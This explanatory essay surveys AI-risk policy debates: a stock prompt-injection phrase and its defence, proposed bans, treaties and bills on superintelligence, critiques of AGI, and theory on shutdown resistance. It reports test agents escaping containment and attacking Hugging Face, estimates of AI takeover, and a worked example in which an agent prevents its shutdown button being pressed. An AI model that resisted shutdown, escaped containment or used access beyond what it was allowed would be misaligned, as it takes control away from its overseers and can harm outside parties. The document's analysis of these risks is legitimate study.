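Some common tricks for manipulating today's chatbots might work less well on Scientist AI. If a user typed "ignore all previous instructions", contextualization would record that somebody wrote those words, so they would not be treated as a command. An attacker could still try to corrupt the training data or cause errors in the software that contextualizes the text.

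These defences work only while the people who run the system keep them on. A government or criminal group with its own copy could remove the guardrail and ask the system anything. LawZero therefore wants to restrict and regulate access, but the theorem does not cover deliberate misuse. On Bengio's own view this is a serious limitation, because he considers a power grab more likely than an accidental loss of control.

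## The case for banning superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The leading laboratories are not waiting to see whether LawZero's design works. Some people therefore want to ban building superintelligence for now, whatever the design. This goes further than Amodei's pacing plan, which would let companies keep building more capable models.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be developed safely and under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition would keep the ban in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe. The Statement does not specify who would decide when either condition had been met.

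Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, businessman Richard Branson and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* noted that the senior leaders of the major laboratories were not on the original list.

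The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines two answers. Transformer reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should build it only after confirming that they could make it safe and control it. Both groups would presumably support a ban today, but only the second would want to lift it once scientists were satisfied that the technology was safe.

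Support for a halt may be weaker than it appears from the headline figure. In the same poll, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and about 64% favoured an immediate pause, so at least 37% favoured both. A newer survey, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that Americans had mixed views about the implications of AI in general.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

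Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI alignment for two decades. They predict that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human.

The argument for a ban starts from the fact that developers grow an AI rather than design it. Engineers write a program that trains the model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody can read those numbers to find out what the model will pursue, or edit them to give it a chosen goal.

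Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the AI's goals will differ from those its developers intended, because many different goals can produce the same good scores in training. They compare this to human evolution. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, which helped them survive and have children. Their descendants invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might come to pursue something that coincided with pleasing them in training, and a superintelligence might find ways to get far more of it without any people. It could kill people simply by taking the land, energy and materials they need to live.

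The last step in the argument is that developers would get only one try. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but an AI too weak to defeat humanity has a reason to behave well, so tests on it may not reveal what it would do when it was stronger. The first real test would come when an AI could defeat humanity, and if that test failed, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

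Few researchers would dispute the first step. The second is less certain. It gives a good reason to expect an AI's goals to differ from the intended ones, but an AI that cared about people imperfectly might still leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely, because very few of the outcomes an AI could prefer include thriving humans. Their argument would be more convincing if training picked goals at random, but human writing and human approval partly shape them.

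The third step depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If the danger grows gradually, researchers can learn from failures that people survive, such as the Hugging Face breach. If AI starts to improve itself within months, they may have little time to learn.

One can support a ban without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), argues that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

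### Aguirre's milder proposal

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a similar policy in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* without predicting that everyone would otherwise die. He thinks people would probably lose control of superintelligence, and also worries about mass unemployment, concentrated power and war between countries racing to build it.

Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties would remain legal, under rules that became stricter as the danger grew. Here is how the idea would apply to some familiar kinds of system:

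| System | Strong in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A program that predicts protein structures | Intelligence | Legal |
| A self-driving car | Autonomy | Legal, with safety rules |
| A chatbot that answers expert questions on any subject | Generality and intelligence | Legal, with stricter rules |
| An agent that can do almost any expert's job unaided | All three | Illegal |

This would preserve many of the medical and scientific benefits people hope for from AI. But the last two rows are hard to separate, because a simple loop can turn a good enough chatbot into an agent. A regulator would have to judge both what a system does when it goes on sale and what people could easily make from it. The best commercial agents have also come much closer to the last row since Aguirre wrote, so his proposal might now require companies to withdraw existing products as well as stop building new ones.

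### What a treaty would require

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and other countries would join. The ban would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

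| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Illegal |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum computation. Aguirre suggested a cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at half that speed, they would reach the lower threshold in two weeks but take four years to reach the upper one.

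At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored chips. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by following supply chains, measuring electricity use and talking to whistleblowers. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects.

A limit on computing is not enough, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as many today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the treaty's most intrusive part, because work on a new algorithm can begin with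 a few lines on a whiteboard.

### The British and American bills

National bills specify penalties in more detail. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. Under ControlAI's draft, a person who built superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

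The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services or the government. It also makes automated AI research a crime with the same penalties. The draft covers projects directed from Britain, so it would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would also outlaw work intended to make an AI much better at hacking. Good intentions would be no defence, so the ban could apply to people building tools to protect computers.

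More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

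The American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would ban more than its title suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. By most definitions that is AGI. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, the bill would ban a product that is already on sale.

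### Hinton's and Christiano's warnings

Hinton does not want anyone to build superintelligence yet, but he does not want AI development to stop. In September 2026 he told Australian radio that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). In an October interview he said that AI would not stop and was too valuable in science, medicine and education to give up. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he wants companies to prove to independent assessors that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. He thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

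A week later, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He does not claim much precision for such numbers. On Australian radio he said only that the risk was well above 1% and well below 99%.

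Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He put the risk at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

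A week later, Christiano put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. A constant risk of 10% a year would compound to 27% over three years, well below 50%, but he expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

Christiano's immediate request is narrower than the Statement's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead if the laboratories later slowed down for safety. The pause would end once security was good enough, even if nobody had shown that superintelligence was safe. Christiano said he was speaking as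 a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, and admitted that few people shared his view.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the objection that a ban would be unenforceable and would drive research underground or into the hands of less trustworthy states. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project would be hard to hide, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity.

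Smaller projects would be easier to hide. A hundred groups of 16 chips, costing about $50 million together, could reach the treaty's upper limit in two weeks if they trained one model over the internet without losing speed. In practice they would lose some speed, but a government could afford many more chips.

Delay also makes a ban harder to verify. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that better AI could weaken it. Kimi K3, a frontier-level model, has since become available for anyone to download. A treaty could prevent people from training its successor at scale, but governments could not recall every copy of K3.

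### Who would enforce it

A body that can inspect every large computer and forbid lines of research would have great power. Under ControlAI's draft, a minister could order a company to stop an activity for six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more.

Supporters of a ban have a good argument if the ban also binds the governments that enforce it. Enforcing a ban gives a government power mainly over chips and laboratories, which is less than the power over everyone that it might gain by racing to superintelligence. ControlAI's ban would bind the British state as well as companies, and the treaty would let the United States and China check on each other. Neither arrangement would protect people if the two countries agreed to break the rules, and smaller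 countries would have little say.

### The cost in lost benefits

Bostrom's argument about delay is stronger against a ban that lasts decades. If building superintelligence now carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, removing the whole risk would justify a ban of about 13 years for people alive today, at the actual death rate of 0.76% a year. A 20-year ban would have to lower the risk by about 15 percentage points to be justified on the same basis.

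This calculation ignores the benefits still available during a ban. If narrow AI tools could prevent half the deaths during the ban, the 13 years would become 26. If future generations also count, even a small reduction in risk could justify decades of delay. But people who put the risk at 10% and care mainly about those alive now have a reason to prefer a short ban to a long one. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept almost any delay because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

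### Whether anyone could show that superintelligence is safe

It may be impossible to show that a superintelligence is safe without building it. A drug company can test a medicine on a few volunteers first, but nobody can expose only a few people to a system that might take over the world. Before building one, scientists would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such tests would reveal what a stronger system would do.

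A ban could also delay the safety research needed to lift it. If Amodei is right, today's models would keep safety researchers usefully busy for an extra year or two. But after ten years of a ban, they might have learned all they could from the models they were allowed to study and be left idle.

Supporters of a ban can reply that if nobody can ever show superintelligence to be safe, nobody should ever build it. This position is consistent, but it means the Statement's conditional ban could be permanent. The conditions would be more useful if they included a standard of proof, such as the highest acceptable risk and the evidence needed to show that the risk is no higher.

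### Amodei's objection

Amodei calls even a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The risk of being overtaken is a strong objection to a country stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, so they want a treaty that includes China. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with present methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

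Such a treaty would be very hard to negotiate, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist. But Amodei's plan also ends with an agreement between democracies and China that each side must be able to verify. A ban would require more from China and especially from the United States, which would give up its lead.

The deeper disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is unclear. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, whereas the Statement's signatories want everyone to stop until scientists agree that it can be done.

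## The case that AGI is the wrong goal

Most people arguing over AGI agree that it is a meaningful goal and that a great deal depends on who builds it and how, but some critics reject these assumptions. Some scientists think AGI is a poor target for research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think how fast AI changes the world depends more on institutions than on AI's capabilities. Others, such as the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, think the goal serves the ideology and power of the people pursuing it. These critics often disagree with one another, and as of 2026 some of their claims have held up much better than others.

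### A poor target for research

In early 2025, sixteen researchers asked their field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), describes six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals. All six exist elsewhere in AI research, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

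| Trap | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they want the same thing | OpenAI's public definition of AGI and the reported $100 billion profit test |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute | Calling a model's ability to link objects to their visual context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical one | Definitions of "universal intelligence" that ignore why some abilities count more than others |
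| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for | At least eight meanings of "generality", which most papers never define |
| Normalized exclusion | A few people choose the goals of a technology meant for everyone | Research that only companies with vast computing power can afford |

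In September 2026, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but did not clearly define the term. Journalists supplied different definitions, which showed that the apparent consensus on what AGI means was an illusion.

Generality debt refers to the decisions that developers can postpone when their system is supposed to do everything, such as whom it should serve and which errors matter most. The name comes from technical debt, the programmer's term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers can postpone these decisions because a general system has no simple test, whereas a hospital that buys a program for reading scans can ask how many tumours it misses.

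Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let users, experts from other fields and the people who label training data help choose them. They also want computing power spread more evenly among different approaches. If the field still wants one overarching aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

That aim is hardly more precise than AGI, and OpenAI's mission already promises AGI that "benefits all of humanity". The best defence of the aim is that researchers have established ways to test whether a tool helps patients or students, whereas a company could build AGI without helping anyone. This works well for a particular tool but gives little guidance to a whole field.

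One alternative is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit this might work, but they doubt it because the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. The ten-ability test that Hendrycks and colleagues published later that year supports both sides. It showed exactly what GPT-5 lacked, such as any way to store long-term memories, but Brockman still used a vague definition of AGI.

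Critics of the goal have a stronger argument from history. The field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. That is a good reason not to put nearly all the computing power behind one approach today, but not to avoid generality, since neural networks succeeded partly because the same methods worked on many different problems.

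### LeCun's different route

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is working on one of the neglected approaches. He left Meta to develop "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, and calls large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun also doubts that human intelligence is general. People can recognize a face in a crowd but struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, so a machine that copied human abilities would copy their gaps too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing AGI with a system that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and would also fill gaps in human abilities.

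This is a better description of what many people want from AI, because it emphasizes learning new skills over having a fixed list of them. But it is at least as ambitious as AGI, and someone would still have to decide what counts as important. LeCun rejects the term "AGI" and the laboratories' method, but he also wants machines that surpass people.

Yann LeCun argues that language is easy for machines and the physical world is hard. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. A world model would instead learn physical laws and causes, and predict the results of its own actions.

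In late November, Yann LeCun argued that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported. Even if he is right, that would not show that the leading laboratories will fail, because they also train models on images and with reinforcement learning. LeCun has a commercial interest in the alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that he was raising $1 billion for his own company while predicting a "big bubble explosion" for others.

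LeCun is also much less worried about safety than the other two Turing winners. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach were "totally preventable", and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is hard to accept because nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. A better test environment might have contained them, but engineers would have to keep improving it as the models got better at escaping.

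### What AI could do by late 2026

AI now does original work in mathematics. An internal version of Astra made advances on ten major open problems, whose solutions could not have been in its training data because nobody had found them. This weakens a common criticism of AI benchmarks, that a model may have seen the answers during training. It also makes it hard to maintain that language models are only "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made famous in 2021.

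Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In an experiment described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, after it forgot where to find some login details.

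Results in AI research are more mixed. Agents have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. OpenAI found that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These achievements count against the view that generality is mainly a marketing idea. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate languages, and she thinks grouping them wrongly suggests that one technology can do everything. The label does cover many unrelated programs, but a single model can now prove theorems, format contracts and build games, so the suggestion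 is much less misleading than it was.

They do not show that AGI is a well-defined goal, or that a model good at mathematics can run a hospital.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the best-known account of why capability may matter less than the laboratories think. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, is a tool people can control and will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did.

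"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. Each happens at its own speed, and a better model speeds up only part of the process. Narayanan's slides on the essay use programming as an example, with language models as the invention and AI code editors as products built on them. Individuals have begun to make simple apps with these editors, but software tailored to each person would require much more adaptation.

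The outside world also limits how quickly AI can learn. A company has to test a driverless car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions to find out how it fails, and many people do not want to be test subjects. Ajeya Cotra put this argument to Narayanan in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that recursive self-improvement would not remove many of the limits on an AI's power, because those limits lie outside the system. However capable a medical AI becomes, for example, it cannot prescribe drugs unless somebody authorizes it to. They also write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They are therefore less concerned than Amodei with how fast capabilities grow, and more concerned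 with resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm.

The Hugging Face breach is a serious problem for this argument. OpenAI was still testing the models when they escaped and attacked another company, so the harm came before deployment. The models also gained access that nobody had given them. External limits protect people only if AI systems stay within them, and systems that are better at hacking can get around them more easily.

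### What they now accept and still deny

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on research tasks with easily checked results. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan had treated self-improvement as a hypothetical development that did not change their conclusions. They and Bommasani now plan to test for it regularly, to get early warning of its effects.

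They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and observe that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption when they try to protect society mainly by slowing capabilities. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions from any disruption, citing resistance to driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials will delay new drugs but ask how to make trials faster.

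They also deny that today's agents can do open-ended AI research. Their evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

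The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. A second run of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

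This is a small experiment, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Both models are also older than Astra. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

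AI's success in mathematics does not contradict these results, because proofs are easy to check, whereas a researcher often has to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether the evidence is good enough.

### How far one bottleneck could slow research

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that work AI cannot do would limit the effects of automation. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

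1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. They conclude that even a hundredfold speed-up in part of the work would bring only a small one overall if many bottlenecks remained. How small depends on how much work is left for people.

| Share of research AI does 100 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The law is therefore reassuring only if much of research is hard to automate. A laboratory that automated 95% of its work could still make 17 years of progress in one year, unless it ran short of something else, such as computing power.

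The best estimate of the current speed-up is much lower. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic commissioned a study from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. If the figure is about right, automated research is already important but not yet explosive.

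### Slow effects on the economy

The economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view best. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the extra investment went on imports. Including the effect of higher share prices brought the total to 0.6%.

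Those figures measure the effect of building data centres, not of using AI, so they do not directly show how slowly AI spreads. Furman's view of productivity is more relevant. He thinks AI has begun to raise it, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns that his GDP estimates come from just one model.

Economists at the Federal Reserve reached similar conclusions using data mostly from before July. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used it lightly or not at all. They found small effects on jobs and productivity, and thought the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes.

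In a July interview with 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman said some firms had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use AI. Most had not adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had learned to use it well and made large gains. He expected other firms to follow, raising annual productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

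The risk that growth can justify depends on how much growth there is. In Jones's model, if a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, growth of 10% a year can justify an extinction risk of up to about 1.7% a year, while one extra percentage point of growth can justify only about 0.17%.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first and still not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. An AI able to do a whole job might require employers to change less than today's tools do. The slow effects so far count against anyone who expected better models to transform the economy by now, but they cannot show whether the effects of more capable agents would also be slow.

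### Ideology and power

Some critics think even Narayanan and Kapoor accept too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a November talk on AI in education, the writer Audrey Watters rejected their label. Critics such as Gebru mainly ask who chose AGI as a goal and whom it serves.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of related beliefs that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs have roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which sought to breed supposedly better people, and that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They say the AGI movement's systems harm marginalized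 groups and centralize power, while its leaders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. It does not predict what people want to do about AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both been prominent transhumanists, but Bostrom would move quickly until AGI exists and Yudkowsky wants a ban. LeCun calls effective altruism "super toxic" but also wants to build machines that surpass people. Profit and national rivalry are enough to explain much of the investment without these philosophies. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, a goal with bad origins can still be worth pursuing.

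Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on that history, and it has become stronger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, but a system meant to work in any environment has no such conditions. Gebru and Torres would rather build systems for defined tasks, with safety tests designed for each. Pachocki, who is trying to build the kind of system they oppose, has described the same difficulty with alignment training, which can fail in situations it did not cover. The drawback of their proposal is also clearer than it was in 2024, because a laboratory that built only narrow systems would have given up Astra's work in mathematics and programming.

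In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT's release, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned that trying to build autonomous machines that outperform people would concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite". They preferred systems that help people work together. Today only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and governments increasingly see AGI as a prize. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (quoted in Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026).

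Amber Sinha argues that utopian hype and panic about rogue machines both distort law and policy. The word "rogue" can make a company's failure sound like an act of nature. OpenAI chose to test dangerous agents in an environment they could escape, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

But the breach also weakens the claim that worrying about uncontrolled AI distracts people from present harms, since uncontrolled AI has now harmed a company. Some remedies would help with both dangers. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could look for discrimination as well as deception, if the law required the company to allow it.

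## Whether capable agents resist being shut down

If AI agents always stopped when people told them to, people could correct many mistakes, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one try would be much weaker. So a large part of the dispute over safety depends on whether capable agents show shutdown resistance, or behaviour that prevents or delays people from switching them off. Theorists predicted it years before any system could show it, and researchers have since tested for it many thousands of times.

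Resisting shutdown is different from exceeding a task. An agent that breaks into computers nobody asked it to touch might still stop as soon as somebody tells it to, while an agent that does only its assigned work might refuse to stop.

### Why theorists expect resistance

The oldest argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Bengio relies on it when he argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. Staying on helps the agent achieve its goal, as do money and computing power, so it could have this reason without fearing death.

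In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) replies to the argument that capable agents will resist being shut down. He says that an agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. He adds that the argument has to cover the cases that matter most, in which the agent would cause a catastrophe by continuing to run. A catastrophe would ruin many of the things an agent might want, so the agent would have to care very little about people to continue. This is less reassuring if the agent does not foresee the catastrophe.

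Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, or stay on and then choose one of nine other permanent outcomes. Assigning ten different rewards to the ten outcomes at random gives shutdown the highest reward one time in ten, so a patient agent that maximizes reward would avoid shutdown 90% of the time. The theorems extend this reasoning to many environments in which staying on keeps more options open.

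"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" does not prove that a trained model will avoid shutdown, because developers do not choose rewards at random and training does not produce perfect maximizers. Power here means roughly the average reward an agent could go on to get across many possible goals, and even a perfect maximizer need not always seek it. In an example from the paper's appendix, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the first move is less likely to be the best one.

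In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar brought the argument closer to how agents are actually trained. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Training then gives no information about situations the agent has never met, so the counting argument applies there again. Thorstad considers this assumption badly wrong about modern systems. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, because it has learned what theft is. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour them in new situations.

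Thorstad is right that models carry over much more from training than the theorem allows. But they can carry over the wrong lesson, as the video game agent did when it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

### Thornley's theorem

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved, without counting rewards, that under certain assumptions an agent will interfere with its shutdown button unless it has no preference between staying on and shutting down. Interfering means making a press either more or less likely. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that it cares about results but not about whether it has tampered with the button.

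For example, suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4.

| What the agent does | Chance that someone presses the button | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a press less likely | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Makes a press more likely | 90% | 4.6 |

The agent does best by preventing anyone from pressing its shutdown button. If it valued shutting down at more than 10, it would try to get itself switched off, which would make it useless.

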